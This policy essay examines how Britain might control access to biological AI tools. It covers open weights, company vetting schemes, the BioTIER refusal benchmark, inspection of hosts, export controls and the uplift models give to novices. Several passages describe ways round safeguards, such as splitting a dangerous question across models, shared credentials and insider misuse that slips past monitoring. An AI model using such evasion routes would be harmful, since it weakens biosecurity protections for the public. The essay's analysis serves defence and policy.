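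For many biological tools, open models do not lag behind closed ones, because the leading model is itself open. In Epoch AI's survey, 23% of models had open weights and 46% had open training data, while only 3.8% were available solely through a hosted service. Controls on access to general models would not cover these tools.

### The case for open weights

Scientists who publish a model's weights usually see it as part of doing the work properly, not as giving up custody. Moulange and colleagues favour more control of biological tools, but they call free access to code, data and methods "the engine of modern science". Other researchers need the model itself to check a result. If a company has updated its hosted model since a paper came out, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

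Open weights also let people build on each other's work. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey started from an existing one, including 58 that started from ESM-2, a family of protein models that Meta had published. Some of those 58 would presumably not exist if each research group had needed permission first.

Open weights also matter for cost and independence. Bengio and colleagues note that leading general models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, which most universities and many countries can't afford. With open weights, a small team can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company would bother with, and a hospital can run one on its own computers and keep patient records on site. Running a model locally also prevents anyone outside from switching it off, as happened to Anthropic's customers under the American export controls of June 2026.

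Supporters add that more people can look for faults in an open model, and that a release does little harm if similar models are already available. The second argument works for any single release but is weaker for a long series. Ten developers can each say truthfully that their model is only slightly more capable than the one before, yet the tenth may be much more dangerous than the first. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about judging each release by the risk it adds.

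Microbiologists have had to limit their openness in a similar way. They publish their methods and share strains with colleagues, but nobody expects a laboratory to send plague bacteria to a stranger on request. Carter and Butchello also argue that open models are not always accessible, because running them requires technical skill and computers. A hosted version with a simple interface might reach more scientists than a downloadable file, particularly at poorer institutions.

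The disagreement is over a fairly small number of tools. Carter and Butchello would leave tools at the lowest of their four risk levels fully open, and expect fewer tools at the top two levels than at the bottom two. Hosting the riskier tools on a server would make science somewhat less reproducible and independent, but someone could still shut them down. Hosting would also cost money. A research group can upload a file in an afternoon, but many groups lose their staff every few years and couldn't keep a service running for long. Carter and Butchello therefore want the funders of biological tools to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly.

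## Access: vetting laboratory staff and vetting AI users

An AI company with full control of its model still has to decide who can use it, and this is much harder than deciding who can work in a laboratory. A British university interviews a new researcher and reads her references before her 30-day wait for access begins. Her colleagues also see how she works, and would probably notice if she knew less virology than her CV suggested.

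An AI company knows only what an applicant writes on a form and what it can confirm remotely. The police could check the applicant for convictions, but that wouldn't show whether someone in another country is really developing a vaccine. In a laboratory, the employer knows what its staff are working on, and the AI companies' schemes mostly try to rely on what employers know about applicants.

### The companies' own schemes

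OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form with a contract attached. Only organisations can apply. The person submitting the form must have a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI also asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders such as regular access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. Approved organisations can use OpenAI's mainline models for the biology described in their application, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

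This looks much like Part 7. In both, an organisation takes responsibility for its staff, keeps track of who has access and reports problems. But no police adviser visits, so OpenAI has to rely on what the organisation tells it and on any further documents OpenAI requests.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They must ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

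OpenAI limits its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to a narrower group. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access for developers building defences such as outbreak detection, and for selected US government and allied bodies with approved public health or biodefence missions. Research teams in any country can apply to the developers' programme if their project has a clear public benefit. Early users include the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. OpenAI appears to decide who qualifies for all three schemes.

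Anthropic offers the same model as Fable and as Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable, the public version, passes questions about life sciences research to the company's Opus models. Mythos answers them itself, but only for members of the Life Sciences Verification Program, and its other safeguards stay on. The programme is for life sciences professionals, but the announcement gives no criteria for admission. When Anthropic set up a plan for verified laboratory heads at universities and non-profits, it still limited those who worked in biology and chemistry to Opus, according to its *expanding support for scientists*. Access to the newest version, Mythos 5.2, also requires an organisation to apply, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a page on a software listings site.

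The US government also has a say in who can use Mythos. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the government, which had already approved the release of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations after the export-control ban in June, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). At its launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on admitting others, including foreign partners. A British university could therefore meet every requirement set by Parliament or Anthropic and still have to wait for the US government. The Home Office could not grant the university access through a veto like the one in Part 7, which would only let it block users.

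Google is less specific than the other two companies about who qualifies. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) promises "trusted researchers" access to its latest systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures, but gives no criteria for who counts as trusted. It also mentions more than 15 partnerships over the previous year. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that governments and biosecurity partners will also get wider access. None of the three companies seems to publish how many applicants it turns down, so outsiders can't tell how strict any of these schemes is in practice.

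### Matching the checks to the risk

In Carter and Butchello's framework for NTI, the checks on users would depend on the tool's risk level and on whether users get a copy of the model or only hosted access.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may have a full copy | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
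| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Hosted access lowers the requirement by one level, because the host can watch what users do. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for access, the user must also give stronger proof of identity, such as a passport or a video call, and evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. The developer checks a specific project by looking at grant documents or contacting somebody else at the institution who knows the plans.

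That last check comes closest to what an employer knows, but Carter and Butchello suggest it only for people who want a full copy of a tool at the highest level. They point out that makers of synthetic DNA go further with risky orders, often asking for a signature from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello ask less of AI users because an AI tool supplies only information.

All these checks help to establish that someone is a scientist, but not that they are harmless, which is what the police look into under Part 7. The two kinds of check could be combined for the riskiest tools. A host would confirm who the applicant is and what they work on, and the Home Office would then look for any reason to refuse them access.

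*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a way to vet users of biological AI tools that borrows from the rules requiring banks to identify their customers and watch for money laundering. Researchers would apply for a tool through their institution, which would confirm their identity and role and vouch for the research. The tool's host would decide which institutions to trust, and would demand more of them for riskier tools. It would also refuse anyone on US government lists of sanctioned people and terrorist organisations, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

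Vouching is the first of three tiers. In the second, software flags any of the tool's designs that resemble known pathogens. In the third, the host looks for patterns over time that don't fit the user's stated research. A person reviews the case before the host suspends anyone. Feldman and colleagues give the example of an influenza vaccine researcher whose designs resemble viral proteins. A reviewer would let the work continue because the designs fit the project. Similar designs from someone who claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer investigation.

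The proposal would check users because nobody can yet reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. That is a fair reason not to rely only on screening designs, but nobody can reliably predict whether a scientist is dangerous either. Someone planning a first attack is unlikely to be on a sanctions list. Having institutions vouch for users probably does more good by giving the host a name to trace and the institution something to lose, since one that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access for all its staff. That risk would make universities careful, though it might also make them turn away anyone unusual.

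### Different answers for different people

Vetting is useful only if the model answers vetted and unvetted people differently. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark was written with this in mind. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 questions, which *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides into three classes.

- **Catastrophe avoidance (249 questions).** These cover the most dangerous topics, such as how to get round the screening of DNA orders. Models should refuse to answer them for any ordinary user, verified researchers included. The authors would make an exception only for biosecurity specialists who had gone through much deeper vetting, so that they could test the models.
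- **Dual-use research (149 questions).** These cover topics such as general methods of engineering viruses. Models should answer them for verified researchers but not for the public.
- **Related biology (144 questions).** These are harmless, though some are close to a dangerous topic. Models should answer them for everybody.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all of the 398 questions in the two restricted classes, while the least cautious refused under 10%. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and the lowest rate was 75%. The harmless questions that cautious models refused were mostly close to a dangerous topic, so these models seemed to misjudge borderline cases rather than refuse biology in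 general.

Some hosted models can therefore separate harmless questions from restricted ones fairly well. The results show much less about whether models can separate dual-use questions, which a verified researcher should get answers to, from catastrophe questions, which nobody should, because the main score combines the two classes. A model that refused every catastrophe question and answered every dual-use one would score 63%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model called Beam a score of 64.6% (about 257 refusals), the second highest of 13 models. Beam might have refused all 249 catastrophe questions, or as few as 108 if it refused every dual-use question. The score is more informative about open-weight models, because any model that refused fewer than half of the 398 restricted questions must have answered at least 50 catastrophe questions.

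The most relevant test of a vetting scheme would use the less restricted version that verified researchers get. That version should answer the dual-use questions and still refuse the catastrophe ones. SecureBio's main scores rate models against what the general public should get, so they don't establish whether OpenAI's special access or Anthropic's Mythos meets this standard.

The questions that models refuse also change over time. In the three months when SecureBio was finishing its study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30% more on the restricted questions without refusing more of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less than before. Companies also differ in what their models refuse, and Marshall and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by putting parts of a dangerous question to several models.

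### Fifty staff and a million applicants

Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose that one applicant in 100,000 intends serious harm, and that vetting catches 90% of such people and wrongly refuses 1% of honest applicants. These assumptions give the following expected results for a laboratory with 50 staff and an AI service with a million applicants.

| | Laboratory with 50 staff | Service with 1,000,000 applicants |
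|---|---|---|
| Dangerous applicants | 0.0005 | 10 |
| Dangerous applicants let in | 0.00005 | 1 |
| Honest applicants wrongly refused | 0.5 | about 10,000 |

Only one such laboratory in 20,000 would let in a dangerous person. The AI service would let in one of ten dangerous people, and to stop the other nine it would turn away about 10,000 honest people.

Only about one in 1,100 of the people refused would be dangerous, so a refusal would be very weak evidence that someone was dangerous. The proportion is the same for the laboratory, since it depends on the rates, not the number of applicants. But a laboratory with one doubtful case can resolve it by phoning a referee, which a company with 10,000 cases can't easily do.

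Using the same rates for both understates the risk from the AI service. An employer knows its staff better than a company knows its customers. Filling in an online form also takes far less effort than getting a job in a high-security laboratory, so the service probably attracts more people with bad intentions. If one in 10,000 of a million applicants were dangerous and vetting caught half of them, the service would admit 50 dangerous people.

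Someone refused by one company can also try another. If four companies each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving the same person, that person would have a 34% chance of getting access from at least one. In practice, the chances wouldn't be independent, because all four companies might accept someone with a real university post and reject someone with a clumsy forgery.

A host can reduce wrongful refusals by vetting only the people who want restricted answers. If 20,000 of the million did, vetting with the 1% error rate would wrongly refuse about 200 honest people instead of 10,000. It would still admit one dangerous person, because all ten would presumably want the restricted answers.

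### The anthrax letters and the trusted insider

Vetting is least effective against a scientist with a legitimate reason for access. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Ivins had worked there for two decades and held a security clearance. He would probably have met all of NTI's criteria, since he had an institutional affiliation, relevant publications and a project that required the bacteria.

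The FBI's conclusion is open to serious doubt. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the evidence. Since the science alone was inconclusive, the case against him depends heavily on circumstantial evidence, and some of his colleagues never accepted that he was guilty. The FBI had already spent years investigating a former Army scientist, Steven Hatfill, before the government cleared him and paid him millions of dollars in a settlement. Even if the FBI was wrong about Ivins too, the letters contained a strain used in laboratory research, so the sender probably had access to a laboratory or help from someone who did.

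A panel led by a psychiatrist reviewed Ivins's medical records and concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance. If that is right, the Army might have stopped him with more careful vetting. An AI company would have less chance of stopping someone like him, because it would never see his medical records.

### Checking requests as well as people

The FBI's case against Ivins included records showing that he had spent unusually long evenings alone in the laboratory shortly before the letters were mailed. The records did not show what he was doing there, and they became useful only years later, when investigators went through them.

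The host of an AI model can record every question and answer, and check each one before the user sees the result. Carter and Butchello report that even simple monitoring, such as counting a user's queries, can reveal unusual use, and they suggest extra checks for people who make a great many queries. A host could also flag a request for designs related to a high-risk pathogen when it comes from someone using a general-purpose tool. A laboratory cannot inspect every step of its staff's work in this way, which is the best reason to think that a host could manage with weaker vetting than a laboratory needs.

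Someone like the sender the FBI described would still be hard to catch through monitoring, because a vaccine researcher who works on a dangerous pathogen has an innocent explanation for most suspicious requests. Feldman and colleagues concede that slow, careful misuse by a genuine member of an institution would be hard to detect, and that no access control fully solves the problem. They also note that comparing designs with known pathogens misses truly new ones.

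Many customers don't want the host of a model to read their work. A drug company's questions, for example, could reveal what it plans to patent. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic is introducing a system for its public model in which business customers keep the data on their own cloud storage and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. This protects trade secrets, but an institution would then be reviewing its own staff. A law could require hosts to keep the records of anyone who uses a restricted biological version of a model, and perhaps to let an outside reviewer see flagged records.

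### Shared accounts

Vetting is of little use if the person using the model is not the person the host approved. Someone who borrows a colleague's laboratory pass still has to walk in, and may meet people who know that colleague. A borrowed password can be used from anywhere, and the host may not notice anything unusual if the borrower's questions resemble the owner's.

An API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a hosted model, is even easier to share. A researcher may leave one in a script that the whole group copies. Anthropic has begun to deal with this in its scheme for security professionals, which has three tiers of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Members of the Defense Access tier must adopt a phishing-resistant sign-in method and stop using API keys by 15 December, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계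 개편* (2026). All members must also let the company retain their data. The same rules would help in biology, though banning keys would inconvenience scientists who run models automatically as part of a longer analysis.

No sign-in method stops an approved researcher from typing in a friend's questions. Under Part 7, a university commits an offence if it gives an unlisted person access to a pathogen once the police have asked for its list. OpenAI's biology contract makes an organisation financially liable instead of exposing it to prosecution. The organisation has a reason to control its accounts because it must cover third-party claims if someone uses its access credentials in breach of the terms.

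### Small and poorer institutions

A well-known university passes most of these checks easily because it has a recognisable email domain, a biosafety committee and staff with many publications. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy favour such institutions over newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. OpenAI's request for a named person in charge of insider threats is reasonable for a drug company, but a five-person start-up or a public health laboratory in a poor country may have nobody in that role.

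Feldman and colleagues would let independent researchers find an institution to sponsor them, and would treat an institution's refusal as a sign of risk. But a university might refuse because it has never heard of the person or doesn't want the paperwork, so people would look dangerous because they lacked connections. Feldman and colleagues reply to such worries that people outside any institution have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. This is fairly convincing for the riskiest tools, since most serious work with their designs needs a laboratory, but less so for a tool that a self-employed bioinformatician could use to analyse ordinary genomes.

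CEPI faces the same problem with an AI platform it is building to speed up vaccine development, which it wants people worldwide to use. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen call for clear, objective criteria that CEPI sets in advance. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 wanted decisions about who is trusted to depend on context, under representative and transparent governance. These aims are in tension. Fixed criteria are predictable, but whoever writes them will have particular kinds of institution in mind. Someone judging each case can recognise that an unfamiliar laboratory is good, but can also be prejudiced against it.

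One of NTI's interviewees wanted a human, rather than automatic checks, to assess the applications. At ten minutes each, a million applications would occupy roughly 100 people for a year. The 20,000 applicants who wanted restricted answers would occupy two people for a year. Any large AI company could afford that, but a university group that hosts its own tool might not be able to.

### Refusal without an appeal

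Someone whom the Home Office excludes under Part 7 can appeal to the Pathogens Access Appeal Commission. A researcher refused by an AI company has no comparable tribunal. Under its biology contract, OpenAI can suspend or end access at its "sole discretion" and without a refund. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host. In the rules for a separate programme that gives scientists free credits, Anthropic describes its decisions as "final and binding". Missing out on free credits matters much less than losing access to a model, but the rules for restricted models may well be similar.

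The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because the Commission hears appeals only against decisions by ministers. If a university keeps a scientist off a project because it doubts her judgement, she can't appeal to the Commission either. But she can look for work at other universities, whereas only a few companies offer the strongest models. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse, so that those users can't move to another platform. Part 7 has no such register. Sharing the lists would make the penalty more effective, but it would also spread one host's mistake to the others.

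If the British government ordered a host to exclude someone, it would be hard to justify giving that person fewer rights than a microbiologist has under the Act. Parliament could require companies to give a reason for their own refusals, with a review by somebody who had no part in the original decision. Companies would object that detailed reasons help attackers to correct their applications. Special advocates like the Commission's could examine the secret reasons, but this would be slow and expensive. If even 5% of the 10,000 honest people in the earlier example appealed, there would be 500 cases, far too many for a tribunal like the Commission. An ombudsman who could see the company's file and order the company to reconsider would be more practical.

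## Inspection, penalties and borders

A rule that hosts must vet their users does little unless someone can check that they comply. Part 7 makes this fairly easy for laboratories. The occupier has given an address, the police can go there and compare the freezer's contents with the inventory, and a court can imprison the people in charge. The state could hold a British host to account in a similar way. But most of the leading hosts are abroad, and people who run a downloaded copy of a model at home haven't told anyone where to inspect it.

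### Inspecting a host

Suppose the company that hosts a listed genome model for 4,000 users is British. The weights may be in a rented data centre that its staff have never visited, so an inspector would learn little from its office address. A more useful notice would name every system that holds a copy of the weights, and the manager responsible for them. The inspector could then check which employees can copy the weights, whether the system records each copy, and whether an alarm goes off when an unusual amount of data leaves. The police power to direct security measures would transfer easily, because the Act doesn't limit it to locks and cameras.

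The access log would take the place of the list of people with keys. An inspector could pick 100 accounts at random and ask for the vetting file behind each one. If the company had approved 3% of its users without proper checks, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it had wrongly approved only four of the 4,000, the chance would be about 10%. Sampling would therefore catch a careless company but probably miss a single dangerous user.

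Refusal records are harder to interpret, because a long list of refusals could mean strict safeguards or a lot of hostile users. The inspector would learn more by opening an ordinary account, putting a private set of test questions to the model, then repeating them from a vetted account. This would cost much less than a day at a laboratory, and the inspector could do it every week. The tests would have to be unannounced, because a host could switch to a stricter version of its model in minutes. The police give two working days' notice before an ordinary visit, but a university can't hide a missing lock in that time.

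The host's files may also be incomplete. If business customers keep their own records, as Anthropic is arranging for its public model, the inspector would need powers over each customer as well.

Even a thorough inspection could confirm only that a host had installed a filter and that the filter had withstood the inspector's attacks, not that it would withstand a cleverer one. The UK's AI Security Institute said in late November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

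### Who would do the inspecting

The police advisers who visit laboratories could assess a data centre's physical security, but probably not its logs. The AI Security Institute has the right expertise but no legal power to inspect anyone. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute is not a regulator. The institute gets access to models before release only if the companies agree, and they don't have to tell it about incidents or act on its findings.

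That arrangement failed briefly this autumn. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that it was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then changed its mind, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October.

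*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to see models, but companies may tell researchers about a weakness that they would hide from an inspector who could prosecute them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather have the institute help build a British industry of private evaluators. The institute would help set the requirements for testing AI in sensitive government uses, and the UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing bodies, would approve firms that met them. Their proposal is for public procurement, but a similar division of labour could work for biology. The institute would write the tests, approved firms would run them, and a regulator with legal powers would act on the results.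 But a firm hoping for repeat business from a host has a reason to be lenient, whereas the police adviser who inspects a laboratory is on a public salary.

### What ministers have promised since October

In October, the AI minister promised to legislate where necessary but gave few details. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, said that ministers would consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of the regime around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It also backed "AI verification", meaning ways to check developers' claims about how they built, tested and assessed their systems. Checking such claims is the skill an inspector of hosts would need most, but the government put off the details of its support to the "coming months". The minister also told companies not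 to release systems whose risks they can't control, but no British law lets him stop them from doing so.

Two parliamentary committees have asked for stronger oversight of AI. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, among them that there is no statutory power to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. The pathogen controls already give the police a similar power to get access to laboratories, and give the Home Secretary a power comparable to halting deployment.

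Prime Minister Andy Burnham's response on 30 November 2026 was mainly international. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a plan for Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, to seek the group's agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee and offered companies the AI Security Institute's help with evaluating their models. Companies can decline the offer, and the announcement does not include a bill on frontier AI.

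The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would cover data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If thieves broke into a British data centre and copied a listed model, the authorities might therefore hear about it quickly. But the bill, as the Prime Minister's Office describes it, would not regulate who may use a model.

ControlAI's privately drafted *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would go further, banning the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI in the UK and creating powers to monitor compliance. But it would presumably not cover a small protein model that could help to redesign a virus.

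### A copy at home

None of these inspection methods works on a private machine. Evo 2 is about 80 gigabytes, so downloading it takes under two hours on an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second, and the traffic looks much like a large video game download. The download site may have recorded the internet address, but a user could instead have got the file from a friend or from one of the many copies that nobody keeps records for.

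The police could search the house with a warrant if the law made holding the file an offence and they had grounds for suspicion, but it is hard to see where those grounds would come from. Someone making ricin at home has to buy ingredients and equipment and may make a mess that somebody notices, whereas someone running a model buys a graphics card, as millions of people do to play games. If the police did seize the computer, they could recognise an exact copy of a listed model by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. But even slight further training changes the fingerprint completely, and encryption may prevent the police from reading the file.

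The same person could also run the model on rented machines. This would restore some control, because the cloud company knows who pays. But the company generally doesn't know what its customers run, and many biological tools are small enough to run without rented machines.

### What UK law could reach

Most of the strongest models come from firms with headquarters in the United States and China, as the Commons committee points out, but Parliament can regulate a foreign company's service to people in Britain. The Online Safety Act 2023 already applies to websites with a significant number of British users, wherever the company is based. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to have the site blocked. The committee is therefore a little too pessimistic when it describes the American and Chinese firms as beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

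An AI law on the same lines could require any host with British customers to vet those who want restricted biological answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have London offices and a good deal of British business, so they would probably comply. A company without either would have less to lose by refusing. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

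Imprisoning managers, as Part 7 allows, would be harder still. Britain's extradition treaty with the United States covers only conduct that is a serious crime in both countries, and a manager in San Francisco who fails to vet British biologists commits no obvious crime under American law.

UK law is easiest to enforce against hosts and users who are physically in the country. A university that runs a biological tool for outside researchers is the simplest case, because its machines, staff and records are probably all in Britain. A person in Leeds who uses a colleague's password to get into a restricted model in California is probably already committing a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which applies to someone acting from Britain even if the computer is abroad.

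A British law on users would not stop an attacker in another country. Less than 1% of the world's population lives in the UK, so nearly everyone else's access to AI models would be unchanged, and a contagious virus made abroad could still reach Britain. Part 7 has a similar limit because it secures only British laboratories. But someone who steals anthrax abroad has to get it into the UK before using it here. A virus in transit needs suitable packaging and often has to stay cold, and customs officers can open the parcel. Importers of many animal pathogens need a licence, and a laboratory that receives a listed agent must already have notified the Home Office. Customs officers have no practical way to inspect a model that arrives over an encrypted connection.

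The American government has far more power over the main hosts. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described it as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A British regime for hosted models would therefore work much better with American cooperation, but the 17-day interruption shows how quickly that cooperation can change.

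### Export control

Governments already use export controls to restrict the transfer of information as well as goods. These controls require a licence to send abroad listed goods or related "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use those goods. British law covers technology sent electronically as well as in documents. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain how the American rules apply to AI and biology.

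The Commerce Department's rules cover unpublished information on producing agents such as Nipah virus and ricin. The State Department's rules are stricter and cover information on biological agents designed or modified for military use. Both sets of rules treat giving controlled information to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). An American who shows a model's unpublished method for producing ricin to a British colleague in California may therefore have exported it to Britain.

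If a public model gave controlled information to a foreign user, that too could be a deemed export, and the company could be responsible. Bloomfield and colleagues think this gives companies a useful reason to test their models. In effect, the rule already regulates access to some biological answers by nationality, although nationality is a poor guide to whether a person is dangerous.

Both sets of rules exclude information that is generally available to the public. This is sensible for textbooks, since a licence can't make a published method secret again. But a model can combine public facts into something new, which may be controlled even though every source was open. Under this exclusion, weights that a company keeps on its servers might need a licence to leave the country, while the same weights on a public website probably would not, even though the website gives far more people access.

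The American rules could also hinder British inspectors. If Parliament required American hosts to hand over records of how their models answered questions about weaponising anthrax, sending those records to Britain might require permission from the State Department. Its exemptions for the UK, Canada and Australia leave out controlled information on biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a first authorisation can take a month or more, though officials can grant one that lasts several years. The Commerce Department's rules are less restrictive for Britain, because some biological information can go without a licence to members of the Australia Group, the 43-member body whose list was the starting point for Schedule 5. Bloomfield and colleagues want a specific exemption for safety testing by approved organisations, which would have to keep records and accept audits.

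The UK government has started to raise AI in the Australia Group. In the year to July 2026 it presented a paper on AI risks to help members understand how new technology affects the group's controls. It also plans to support extra controls on toxins, equipment and technologies, but hasn't said whether these would include AI models. The group makes decisions by consensus, and each member applies them through its own law. China, which produces the strongest open-weight models, is not a member.

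China has its own export controls, and in 2020 it added some AI technologies to its list. If it required approval to publish a model's weights, the requirement could slow new releases, but people in Britain could keep using and sharing the Chinese models already released.

### Should it be a crime to have the weights?

If nobody can stop a download, the state could punish people for keeping the file. The UK government proposed this in February 2025 for AI tools designed to create child sexual abuse images. Its Crime and Policing Bill included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a tool, punishable by up to five years in prison. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which critics read as making it a crime to download a Chinese model. For models that could cause other harms, the Business,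 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggests criminalising misuse, which would leave mere possession lawful.

A possession offence would let the police act before an attack without proving what the person planned. Part 7 already works somewhat like this, since an occupier who holds anthrax without having notified the Home Office commits an offence whatever their reason. A possession offence would also lead respectable websites to take down listed models and universities to delete their copies, and the police could destroy any copies they found.

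However, the offence would apply to everyone who had downloaded a model before ministers listed it. Most of them would be students and researchers, who might never learn of the listing. The people most likely to obey would pose no danger. Enforcing the offence against anyone else would mean searching private computers, with little evidence of whose to search. A conviction might also depend on what a modified copy could do, which the defendant may never have tested.

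Existing law covers much of what the offence is for. Producing a biological weapon can bring a life sentence under the Biological Weapons Act 1974. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess an article in circumstances that suggest a terrorist purpose or, without a reasonable excuse, to hold information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. The Southport attacker pleaded guilty to the information offence for possessing an al-Qaeda manual. The courts have limited that offence to information that is by its nature designed to help terrorists, so it would almost certainly not cover a general model, though it might cover one trained specifically to plan attacks.

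A narrower offence, modelled on the child abuse one, would make more sense in biology. It would cover only models that somebody has made or adapted to help cause disease, so it would apply to a copy of Evo 2 retrained for that purpose but not to Evo 2 itself. It would still need a defence for vaccine researchers, because a model trained on dangerous viruses may have many legitimate users, unlike an image generator built to depict child abuse.

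## What gating AI users would prevent and what it would cost

Even if enforcement worked perfectly and no unvetted person could get a dangerous answer out of a hosted model, the number of attacks this prevented would depend on how much the attackers needed the model. An attacker must have anthrax to carry out an anthrax attack, but people planned biological attacks long before language models could help them.

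The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories in the early 1990s. Its attempted attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax caused no known casualties. The anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 was a nearly harmless strain used in animal vaccines. With a good AI model, the cult's scientists might have learned that they had the wrong strain, but they would still have had to find the right one.

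### An ingredient and a source of help

Suppose 100 people try to attack with a particular virus, and 2% would succeed with a model's help and 1% without it. Keeping the virus from all of them would prevent two successful attacks, while keeping only the model from them would prevent one.

More generally, if N people attempt an attack, and a fraction p succeed with the model and q without it, a perfect gate on the virus prevents Np attacks and a perfect gate on the model prevents N(p − q). If p − q, the model's uplift, is small, even flawless vetting of its users achieves little. A gate on the model would be more valuable than this formula implies if access also encouraged people to try who would otherwise have given up, or made successful attacks worse.

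Advice is also harder to take back than a pathogen. If the Home Secretary excludes a scientist under Part 7, the scientist loses access to the material, however long they have worked with it. When a host closes an account, the user still knows what the model has already told them.

### Novices on paper and at the bench

Two studies from February 2026 compared novices who could use large language models with novices who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covered eight sets of computer-based tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that model parts of making a virus from DNA. The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

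| What the novices did | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| All computer-based tasks (accuracy) | about 5% | over 17% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (mean score) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (mean score) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Completed the core laboratory tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who stayed to the end | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

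The computer study's headline figure is that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate. This seems to be an odds ratio, since accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, but the effect is large either way. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory work, novices with models scored above the 22.1% that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives for virologists answering questions in their own fields.

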